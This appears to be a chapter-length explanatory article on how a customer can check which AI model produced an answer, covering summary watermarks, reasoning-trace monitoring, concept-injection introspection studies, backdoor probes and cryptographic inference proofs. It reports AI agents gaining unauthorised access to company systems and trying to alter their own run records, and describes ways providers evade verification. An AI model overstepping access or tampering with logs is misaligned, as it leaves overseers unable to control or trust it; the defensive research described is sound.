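### An identity check in the summary

Summaries could still help identify the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, from October 2026, proposes SUMMARK, a system that puts a watermark in the summary and leaves the answer unchanged.

Before the service starts, an auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of tokens for each model, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The lists for any two models overlap only partly. The auditor then trains a small adapter for each model that makes its summaries use the listed tokens more often. The provider switches the adapter on only while the model writes a summary. To check a summary later, the auditor counts the tokens from the claimed model's list and calculates a score:

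Z = (C − μ) / σ

C is the count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation that the auditor measured beforehand on that model's summaries, adjusted for length. If genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 100 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8, then a 200-token summary with 64 would score −4.5, and the auditor would reject the provider's claim.

The researchers tested four small open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They set the threshold so that the check wrongly rejected 1% of genuine summaries. Averaged over seven pairs of models, the check caught 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics tasks, 97.5% on general problems and 100% on programming tasks. On the hardest pair it caught 87.4%. A conventional text classifier applied to the same summaries without watermarks caught only 52% on general problems. The quality of the models' answers barely changed.

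SUMMARK also works on individual summaries, whereas tests that compare an API's answers with a reference need many outputs. But if one summary in 100 came from a substitute, about half of the rejected summaries would be genuine.

The watermark survived deletions, cuts and reordered sentences. A bilingual rewrite, which replaces many of the words, reduced detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case, so a contractor that translated or polished the summaries could unintentionally destroy the evidence. A dishonest provider could also train its own adapter to imitate the watermark, and in the worst case the check accepted 63% of these forged summaries. The check usually detected when a host had reduced a model to 8 bits, but for the smallest model it caught only 11% of such cases on mathematics and 4% on programming.

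The larger obstacle is that SUMMARK requires the provider to give a trusted auditor access to its models in advance and to run the auditor's adapters without being able to copy them. The auditor must also keep the key secret. Even then, the check covers only the summary, not the answer. A provider using separate systems could have a cheap model write the answer and the advertised model write a genuine, watermarked summary of it. The researchers say that closing this gap would require either a link between the answer and the summary or attestation of the service itself. The watermark also does not show whether the reasoning is faithful.

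### How far to rely on it

The argument for using written reasoning is that it has already helped to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found that a monitor was far more effective when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and expected the gap to widen for complex work. A bug planted in 10,000 lines of code is hard to find by reading the code, but easy to suspect if the agent has written "Let's hack". Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that reasoning traces may not perfectly reflect a model's computations but says that they often correlate meaningfully with its high-level reasoning. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, adds that recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in traces and logs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

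Sceptics can accept that monitoring caught these cases and still worry that people will treat a clean trace as proof that nothing is wrong. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues accept that monitoring has worked but warn that changes in training, data or scale could undermine it. In Google's run, a developer that checked only the words used in the traces would have become more confident as the model's behaviour got worse.

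A recipient can reconcile the two positions by giving more weight to an admission in the trace than to the absence of one. If the model wrote in its trace that it skipped the photographs, the insurer has good reason to reopen the assessment. This is better evidence than an apology made after an accusation, because the model wrote the trace while doing the work. If the trace shows nothing wrong, the insurer should still check a sample of assessments against the photographs. A trace is even less likely to reveal a steering vector, unless the model can notice and report changes to its own activations.

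The decline in monitorability also affects who is accountable for a mistake. *Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026), argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers must not sacrifice scrutability for new capabilities. The article begins with the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

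The insurer's problem is smaller but has the same structure. Suppose the contractor's model overvalues a car because it copied the repair estimate. If the system prompt included an instruction to trust estimates, the contractor is probably responsible. If the estimate contained a hidden instruction, the policyholder is. If the model learned the shortcut in training, the insurer may have a complaint against the developer. All three causes could produce the same two pages, and a faithful trace might be the quickest way to tell them apart.

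Without one, the insurer would need records that don't depend on the model's account, such as the full input and a log of which files the software opened. Rein recommends treating an agent's reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and treating the systems that record them as security-critical. OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter their own run records, although the evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with their reasoning. The contractor should therefore keep its logs where the model can't write to them.

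## Whether a model can report that its internal state was altered

A steering vector leaves no record in the conversation, so a model could report one only if the altered activations caused it to. If models did this reliably, the insurer could have the contractor ask its model whether anyone was steering it. Researchers have spent a year testing whether models can do this and still disagree about what the results mean.

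### Injecting a concept

Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model's convincing self-description proves little about its internal state. Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding a known concept to a model's activations and checking whether the model reported it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested several Claude models and first published the experiments in late 2025.

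To find the direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. Lindsey did the same with other words and subtracted their average:

v(dust) = h(dust) − average h(other words)

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed this question and wrote its answer, Lindsey added the direction at one layer, as a host would to steer a model. Control trials used the same prompt with no injection.

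Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by writing "dust" for no apparent reason and then inferring from its own text that something was wrong, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials without an injection, no production model reported one. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes reported the thought only after writing the word for it.

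Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually missed weaker injections, while stronger ones took over its answer or garbled it. An injection could also influence an answer that denied it. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" produced the most successes. Random directions had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100.

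The insurer's question would probably be vaguer than Lindsey's. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Its answer suggested awareness of the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 trials with an injection.

### Explanations that need no introspection

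*Introspection or entropy?*, an essay about experiments on open-weight models, explains such results in two mechanical steps. First, the injection disturbs the model's calculation and makes it less confident in answering "no". Then, if the model happens to write "yes", it will probably name the right concept, because the injected vector is still raising the probability of related words. The essay calls the second step concept leakage.

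Let g be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−g). Suppose that without an injection, g is −6 for the question about injected thoughts and −16 for "Is the Earth flat?" The model then answers yes to the first question about 0.25% of the time and almost never to the second. If an injection shrinks both values of g to a quarter of their size, they become −1.5 and −4. The model then reports an injected thought 18% of the time but says that the Earth is flat only 1.8% of the time.

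Lindsey had checked whether injections simply made the model say "yes", and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The example shows that this check might miss such an effect, because when "yes" starts out extremely improbable, its score can rise a long way before the answers visibly change.

The essay's experiments therefore compare the scores directly in 14 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, using 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths. On average, an injection moved the question about injected thoughts towards "yes" by almost exactly as much as it moved questions about plain facts, but the models differed widely. One small Qwen model moved 4.14 points further on the injection question than on the factual ones, while a larger one moved 2.83 points less.

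A second test compared prompts that named the injected concept with prompts that named a different one. For example, the prompt might ask about an injected thought of "oceans" while the vector for "masquerades" was active. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the two concepts matched. This suggests that the models were responding to any disturbance without identifying its content.

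The essay also tested questions whose correct answer is "yes". If injections weaken all confident answers, they should push the answer to "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", and in several models they did. A few models moved the other way, which the author can't fully explain. The mechanical account fits much of the evidence but doesn't fully explain the results from these 14 models.

### A year of replications

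Other results on open models are also mixed. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reported only 0.3% of injected concepts when asked plainly. When the prompt included information about how introspection works in AI systems, the model reported 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. According to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vague and poetic passages about resonance and echoes changed the model's scores by similar amounts, so the information didn't have to be accurate.

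The Qwen model's middle layers contained clear signs of the injection even when the model answered no, and those signs faded in the last few layers. Vogel (2025) had earlier found in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* that the final layers of a 32-billion-parameter open model seemed to suppress reports of an injection.

Size alone doesn't produce the ability. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result on a much larger model, even after its author tried several layers and injection strengths. The scoring may partly explain this, since it required the model both to detect the injection and to name the concept. The post cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models can detect an anomaly without identifying it.

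Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input, and concluded that models may be detecting anomalies in general. For the insurer, this would make even a correct alarm ambiguous, because the model might be reacting to a steering vector or to a badly scanned repair estimate.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviewed the year's results, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much the rival explanations could account for. It also examined how "no" answers are affected by the fact that models often deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AI systems. Such a denial may have nothing to do with whether the model detected an injection.

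Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it, though no definitive conclusion is possible yet. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are closed models, whose internals outsiders can't test. Shiller therefore thinks researchers at the companies that make these models should have to show that they differ from open ones.

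Defenders of the original finding can cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote with Macar, Yang and colleagues. The study found moderate detection and no false positives across varied prompts, and reported that no single linear confound could explain the detection. The lack of false positives is weak evidence against the mechanical account, because a model that starts out very confident of "no" would produce none whether or not that account is correct.

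Lindsey's own control against leakage is more persuasive. Injecting a word could make the model more likely to talk about it, and claiming to detect a thought would give the model an opportunity to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

*Latent Introspection* also offers evidence that the content of an injection can affect the report. The researchers injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and asked the model which of the nine it was. Perfect identification would have required about 3.17 bits of information. The model's choices supplied 0.61 bits with the ordinary prompt and 1.05 bits with the more helpful one, whereas a general disturbance would have supplied none.

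### What an answer is worth to the insurer

An alarm that only detects anomalies could be useful, whether or not it counts as introspection. The insurer mainly needs to know how often the model reports steering when it is present and when it is absent. Training can improve these rates considerably. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained small adapters that let models detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false positives. The models also named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training.

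If the insurer starts with a 1% suspicion that someone is steering the contractor's model, a "no" changes it as follows:

| Model and question | "Yes" with steering | "Yes" without steering | Chance of steering after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, after an explanation of injection | 20% | 0% | 0.80% |
| Opus 4.1, asked only about anything unusual | 42% | 20% | 0.73% |
| Model trained to detect steering | 95.5% | 0% | 0.05% |

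The first row treats every answer that failed Lindsey's test as a "no". For an untrained model, the answer hardly changes the insurer's suspicion. A "yes" after an explanation of injection is stronger evidence, but 100 control trials are too few to rule out false positives. A false-positive rate of 3% would produce none in 100 trials about 5% of the time. At that rate, a "yes" would raise the insurer's suspicion from 1% to only about 6%.

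The insurer would probably get worse results than these in practice. Lindsey injected recognisable concepts at the strength that gave the best results, but a provider hiding a safeguard would want the weakest vector that worked. A vector that makes answers a little more superficial may also be harder to name than "dust". The result in the third row depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, because a provider that can train a model to report steering can also train it to deny steering, or tell it to in the system prompt.

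Training an adapter, unlike steering, may teach a model something about its new behaviour. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to take risks and found that the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to weigh the features of a choice in particular ways, and the models could then report how much weight they gave each feature. But a model that can describe a trained preference may be unable to report that an adapter caused it, or that somebody switched the adapter on for one customer.

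Models often lack even simpler facts about themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that without a system prompt, recent Claude and OpenAI models could name little more than their family, like the models that Cai and colleagues tested. They couldn't identify their version or their tier, such as Haiku or Opus. In ordinary chat products, the system prompt provides this information.

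*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes a definition of introspection that is useful to a recipient. A model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. In the paper's experiments, models appeared to reason successfully about their own temperature settings but did not meet this standard. By the same reasoning, if another model could detect steering just as well by reading the contractor's assessments, the insurer would gain nothing by questioning the original model.

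### Looking inside the model

An analyst who has the original weights can check for steering without asking the model, by running the same text through an unmodified copy and subtracting its activations from those of the suspect service. In the earlier two-number example, steering changed (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), so the difference is (−0.5, 0.5), the steering vector multiplied by its strength. The two sets of activations should match, apart from rounding, until the layer where the host added the vector. At that layer, the same difference should appear at every token the host steered.

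An adapter leaves a similar trace in the weights. Subtracting the original matrix from the modified one gives W′ − W = BA. If B has eight columns, the difference can contain at most eight independent directions, even in a matrix with thousands of rows. Retraining the whole matrix would normally change it in many more directions. If the host keeps the adapter in a separate file, the analyst needs that file too, because the main weights will show no change.

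Both comparisons require the host to give access to the model it actually runs for customers. A host could instead hand over activations from an unmodified copy, or supply weights that it doesn't use for customers. Many changes also have innocent purposes, so an analyst who finds a difference still has to work out what it does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that could help show whether a model's internal state was altered. One model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention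 it. The tool might also be able to describe a steering vector in words. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Dormant changes are harder to find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model's activations may look ordinary on text without the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) considered this problem for "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models modified so that they rarely refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a user who finds a difference learns very little about whether somebody also added a backdoor.

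Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They used a probe, a simple classifier based on a direction in the activations associated with some property. Anthropic had proposed building such probes from a few general questions to catch "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. Shifting the activations along the direction from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than shifting them along random directions. No single shift disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without damaging them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

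The failure to disable the backdoors shows that a user can't rely on a general-purpose push to make a suspicious model safe. The probes may still be able to detect the backdoors, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without being what makes it work, much as a car's warning light can indicate a fault without causing it.

Studying the weights may be more productive. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small calculating units within a model, before and after fine-tuning. They tested this on models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and found it helped an auditor discover what the training had added. The method still requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

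Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that checks with no reference model flagged 91.4% of tampered test models, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in 100 had been tampered with, only about 9% of the flagged models would actually be tampered ones. Such a check could help a contractor choose which downloaded models to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a supplier.

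### Access and responsibility

Whether the contractor can use these methods depends on its arrangement with the model's supplier. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can record the activations and compare the weights with the developer's release. If a host runs the same model, the contractor can download the original weights but usually can't inspect the activations that produced a particular assessment. With a closed model, it normally has access to neither the weights nor the activations. The developer could inspect the system or let an outside auditor do so, but the insurer would then depend on their findings.

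Suppose an auditor found a vector that made the contractor's model recommend fewer inspections. The developer might have added it as a poorly targeted safeguard, the contractor might have added it to meet its promised turnaround, or an intruder at the host might have added it to help fraudulent claims through. The vector would be identical in all three cases. To find out who was responsible, the insurer would need a record of who had loaded it, on whose authority, and which requests it had affected.

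## FlashProve: cryptographic proof of which model answered

A cryptographic proof lets a recipient check which model produced an answer without the original weights or access to the running service, both of which an auditor needs to look for an adapter or a steering vector by comparing activations. In November 2026 Anthropic, working with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for large language models. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response.

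Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, quotes the researchers' example of a developer who claims that a frontier cybersecurity model has checked a software library. The library's users can't verify that claim, and the insurer has the same problem with the contractor's assessments. FlashProve won't solve this problem soon, because neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

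### From commitment to proof

The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. This kind of commitment relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value that looks random. If the provider changed even one weight, the commitment would no longer match, and finding other weights that matched would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

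The provider then runs the model and delivers the answer. Afterwards, a chip processes the finished text again and produces a proof that the committed model generated it. The recipient's software takes the commitment, the text and the proof, and accepts or rejects them.

FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". They are zero-knowledge because they reveal nothing about the weights, and succinct because they are far smaller than the computation they describe. "Non-interactive" means the provider sends a single file and answers no further questions. An argument of knowledge shows the recipient that the provider has weights that match the commitment, assuming nobody has enough computing power to break the cryptography.

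### Checking a multiplication without the weights

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so a proof system needs a cheap way to check a multiplication. Suppose the activations for two tokens form the matrix X and the weights of one layer form W. A semicolon starts a new row:

X = (1, 2; 3, 4)

W = (5, 6; 7, 8)

The provider reports that the product is Y = XW = (19, 22; 43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and uses them to combine the columns of Y:

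Yr = (19 + 2 × 22, 43 + 2 × 50) = (63, 143)

If Y is correct, the checker gets the same result by multiplying W by r and then multiplying X by that product. Wr is (17, 23), and X times (17, 23) is (63, 143), which matches Yr, so the check passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, Yr would have been (63, 145) and the check would have failed.

The checker could have missed the error by chance, since r = (1, 0) would have multiplied the wrong entry by zero. Real systems make this unlikely by drawing the numbers in r from a huge range. If there are two billion possible values, a wrong product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 50 million multiplications for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, while multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion.

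So far the checker has used W, which the provider wants to keep secret. A second pair of random numbers, s = (1, 3), solves most of this problem by combining the rows as well. On the left, 1 × 63 + 3 × 143 = 492. On the right, combining the rows of X gives (10, 14), so the whole product becomes a weighted sum of the four secret weights:

10 × 5 + 20 × 6 + 14 × 7 + 28 × 8 = 492

The checker can compute the multipliers 10, 20, 14 and 28 from s, X and r alone, so the provider needs to supply only the total and a proof that the total comes from the committed weights. If the provider had secretly changed the last weight from 8 to 9, its reported Y would give 520, while the committed weights would still give 492.

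Unlike this example, a full proof system masks totals like 492 with random numbers, because enough of those totals would reveal the weights. It keeps the activations secret for the same reason. It also links each layer's check to the next, so that only the committed weights and the text remain to be checked. Steps other than multiplication need their own checks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of a DeepSeek model and covers several of these steps, including softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

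The random numbers must also come after the provider has fixed its answer. A provider that knew r = (1, 2) in advance could report a top row of (21, 21) instead of (19, 22), and the check would still give 63. In a live exchange, the checker would wait for the answer before choosing r. In a non-interactive proof, the software computes r by hashing everything the provider has already fixed, so any change to Y also changes r. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the system uses hash functions this way to turn a question-and-answer procedure into a single proof, and Anthropic says the design should withstand quantum computers.

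### Speed and cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its parts and uses about 17 billion weights. The prover's work depends on those 17 billion, and it loads the weights from ordinary memory a layer at a time, so one Nvidia H100 chip is enough. The main results come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and from Razzaq:

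| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving one request at a time | 17 tokens a second |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB, plus a single download of about 6.5 MB for the commitment |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
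| Extra GPU time | About 72 times that of ordinary running, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, only one earlier system had proved Maverick's output, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. That is more than 5,000 times as fast, although some of the gain may come from different hardware and from proving many requests together. A single request would take about a minute.

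*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also presents a system for proving a language model's whole computation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable announced a prover in August 2026 that handles 16,000 tokens and also runs on one H100, though the company labelled its benchmarks alpha results. An earlier preprint that noze cites gave 150 seconds per token for a much smaller Llama model on one processor core. At that rate, 1,024 tokens would take nearly two days. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an overview from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

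FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens. A two-page assessment of about 1,000 words would exceed that even without the system prompt, the repair estimate or the photographs. Attestable's limit would leave room for the text.

Proving every answer would multiply the computing required by 70 or more, but a recipient may need only a few proofs. Since FlashProve works from finished text, the insurer could choose assessments at random after receiving them and demand proofs for those. If the host had used a cheaper model for one request in ten, a random sample of 29 assessments would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the cheaper model. In the earlier claims example, a statistical test needed about 3,700 queries for an 80% chance of detecting the same cheating. Proving one answer in a thousand would add between 7% and 10% to the host's GPU time.

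Unlike the statistical tests, a proof covers one particular text. If a policyholder disputed the assessment of 14 March, the host could prove months later which model wrote it, as long as the host had kept the full input, the output and the committed weights. The insurer's contract would have to treat a missing proof as a failed one, because a host that had swapped models could otherwise claim to have lost a file it needed for the proof.

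### The Lean proofs

A mistake in a proof system could cause it to accept false proofs. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wrote the system's main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

The Lean proofs show that the protocol is zero-knowledge, complete and sound. Completeness means an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

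The release includes two programs for checking proofs. One is written in C++ for everyday use. The other is written in Lean and is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The two programs agreed on every test proof. In an important dispute, the insurer could run the Lean program as well.

However, Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code all describe the same system. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether those definitions match what the designers meant. If the formal definition of the model left out a layer, for example, Lean could prove a theorem about the wrong model. Someone therefore has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and Anthropic supplies an interactive visualiser to help.

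Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's designers, had already tried this approach on another cryptographic system. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to formalise the main theorems from thirty pages of new arguments. The result was strong evidence that the theorems followed from their stated assumptions, but Dalal did not consider it a substitute for thorough peer review.

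The prover, the program that creates the proofs, has not been formally verified. This matters more to the provider than to the recipient. A sound checker should still reject any false proof from a buggy prover. But the prover also generates the random masks that hide the weights, and a bug in that step could leak the weights. A company whose weights are worth billions may want better assurance than a manual audit before using FlashProve.

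### What the proof has to cover

The value of a proof depends on the exact claim that the checking software verifies. "This model produced this text" can mean several things.

The claim has to cover the model's whole input. A proof system can show the checker all of the input, or it can keep part of it secret and prove only that some hidden text, followed by the visible text, led to the answer. A provider with a confidential system prompt would prefer the second option, but it would let the provider put anything in the hidden text. A compromise is to publish a commitment to the system prompt as well. The insurer still couldn't read the prompt, but it could confirm that every assessment used the same one.

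The claim must also specify how the model chose each token. Suppose the committed model gives "repair" a probability of 70% and "write-off" 30%, and a cheaper model substituted for it has written "write-off". If the host runs the committed model over the finished text, it can prove that the model gave "write-off" a 30% probability, but not that the model chose it. If the rule is to take the most likely token, the proof fails, because the committed model would have written "repair".

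With sampling, the host also needs a random number. It might write "repair" if the number is below 0.7 and "write-off" otherwise. A host that can pick the number afterwards can justify either word, so the number has to come from something outside its control, such as a hash of the request and a customer-supplied value. The host must also be unable to try again. If it can run the model three times with fresh numbers and choose which answer to deliver, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one "write-off", and the proof for that answer would be valid.

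A more technical problem is that chips normally run models with floating-point numbers, which they round after each step, while cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers. Designers therefore tend to convert the model's calculations to integers. According to noze, Attestable describes its use of integers in matrix multiplication as a temporary limitation. The converted model occasionally picks a different token than the original when two have almost the same score. If that happened to one token in a thousand, a text of 1,024 tokens would match completely only 36% of the time. An honest host would then fail most checks unless it generated and proved its answers with the same arithmetic, or the claim allowed for small differences.

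Precision also affects the speed comparison, because Anthropic proved a 4-bit version of Maverick but compared its speed with that of an 8-bit version running on eight chips. Exact precision helps recipients, however. The 4-bit and 8-bit weights have different commitments, so a host that promised one and served the other could not produce a valid proof, whereas several statistical tests could not reliably detect 8-bit versions.

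Finally, someone has to vouch for the commitment, because it doesn't show whether the weights behind it are those of Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus or some other model. With an open model, an auditor can compute the commitment from the published files. With a closed model, the developer has to publish the commitment under the model's name, and everyone has to see the same one. Otherwise, a provider could give each customer a different commitment, serve each of them a different model, and still produce a valid proof for every answer.

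If an independent evaluator received proofs with the answers it tested, it could publish its results together with the commitment. The insurer could then check that the model behind an assessment was the one the evaluator had examined. This would also expose a developer that gave evaluators a better model than it gave its customers. Сизов reports that the researchers had this kind of cheating in mind.

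### Five changes

Suppose the contractor's host has published a commitment to a model's original weights. Suppose also that each proof covers the full input and a fixed sampling rule, and that the insurer receives the proof, the input and the unedited output. The host, or somebody with access to its servers, could change the assessment in five ways:

| Change | Does the proof fail? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
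| A cheaper model writes the assessment | Yes, unless the committed model would have written the same text | The committed weights lead to different tokens |
| The host switches on an adapter | Yes, if it changes the text | The host used W + BA, but committed to W |
| The host adds a steering vector | Yes, if it changes the text | The committed computation has no step that adds a vector between layers |
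| The host adds a line to the prompt | Only if the insurer notices the line or knows what the input should have been | The model worked correctly on the altered input |
| The developer trained a limit into the weights before committing to them | No | The limit is part of the committed model |

The exception for identical text matters little to the insurer, because it still receives the answer it paid for. If a cheap model and the committed model both answer "repair", the host can run the committed model afterwards and produce a valid proof.

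A proof is far better evidence of whether a provider has used an adapter or steering vector than the model's answers or its account of its own state. Adapters and steering vectors were two of the three methods Anthropic named for its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had committed to the unmodified weights and offered proofs on demand, customers could have detected its use of either method. However, a provider could define the committed computation to include an optional adapter or a vector of its choice, and the proofs would then pass with the change switched on. An auditor should therefore read the definition of the computation as well as compare commitments.

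Anthropic's third method was prompt modification, and whether a proof would reveal it depends on who can see the input. An engineer who typed a question would notice if the proof covered that question plus an extra line. The insurer didn't type the prompt, so it would have to read the contractor's whole prompt or compare it with one agreed in the contract. The same inspection could reveal an instruction hidden in a policyholder's repair estimate, because the proof would cover the text as the model received it. Kind, a blogger who lists the guarantees that verifiable inference should provide, argues that developers need such checks because AI companies have silently changed both inputs and models.

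A limit or backdoor that the developer trained into the weights passes every check. Anthropic could have proved each answer from Claude Fable 5.2 without revealing anything about the research abilities it had held back in training. The proofs would still have helped to settle the dispute of November 2026. If customers had received valid proofs for disappointing answers, under a commitment to the ordinary weights and with nothing added to their prompts, they could have ruled out a change at serving time and known to look for the cause in the model or in the software on their own side.

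If a model uses tools, the proof needs to cover its tool calls too. Suppose the contractor's model looks up the price of a door through a search tool. A proof of the model's computation alone would be valid even if the returned price were fabricated. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by proving an agent's tool calls together with its model calls, since a malicious provider could fabricate either. Its proofs cover tools that the provider runs itself.

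If one of the contractor's employees later corrected a sentence, the proof would also no longer match the text. The insurer would then need the original output to see what had changed.

### Cheaper checks that compare activations

A checker who has the weights can avoid most of this work by rerunning the model. Getting exactly the same result is hard, because chips add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. For example, if a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000, because each sum would round back down. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Small differences like this spread through the model, so two honest runs rarely produce identical activations.

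TOPLOC, a method from 2025, allows for these differences. For every 32 tokens the model generates, the host encodes the positions and values of the largest activations in a 258-byte polynomial. The checker later runs the same model over the finished text and accepts it if its own largest activations nearly match the encoded ones. Large activations are useful because rounding hardly affects which ones are largest, while a different model produces a different set.

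In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or precision and flagged no honest runs, even when the host and the checker used different chips. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together. For 1,024 tokens, TOPLOC's records take about 8 kilobytes, compared with nearly 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof.

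TOPLOC would probably detect an adapter or a strong steering vector, because both alter the activations. A very weak vector might stay within the method's tolerance for rounding. TOPLOC would also detect a hidden line in the prompt if the checker used the prompt it believed the host had used, whereas a FlashProve proof would not reveal that line unless someone read the input. Neither method would detect a limit trained into the original weights.

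The method is easier to cheat than a cryptographic proof. A host could have a cheaper model write the assessment and then run the advertised model over the finished text, which costs much less than generating the text with the advertised model. The recorded activations would be genuine even though the advertised model chose none of the words. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check how likely the advertised model was to write those words, or fix the random numbers in advance and repeat the sampling.

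TOPLOC's main limitation for recipients is that the checker needs the weights and a chip that can run them. If the contractor uses an open model on somebody else's servers, the contractor can rent a machine for an hour and check a sample of assessments. The insurer could hire an auditor to do the same. With a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can repeat the computation, and the insurer has to rely on what they report.

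Several proposals from 2026 try other ways to reduce the computation required. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, an Argentine research group, worked with the company LambdaClass on CommitLLM, which lets a provider of open-weight models keep its normal GPU servers. The provider commits to its work as it answers and has to justify it only when a customer asks for an audit. The designers present CommitLLM as a compromise between statistical fingerprints, which a host can fool, and zero-knowledge proofs, which they consider too computationally demanding for real services.

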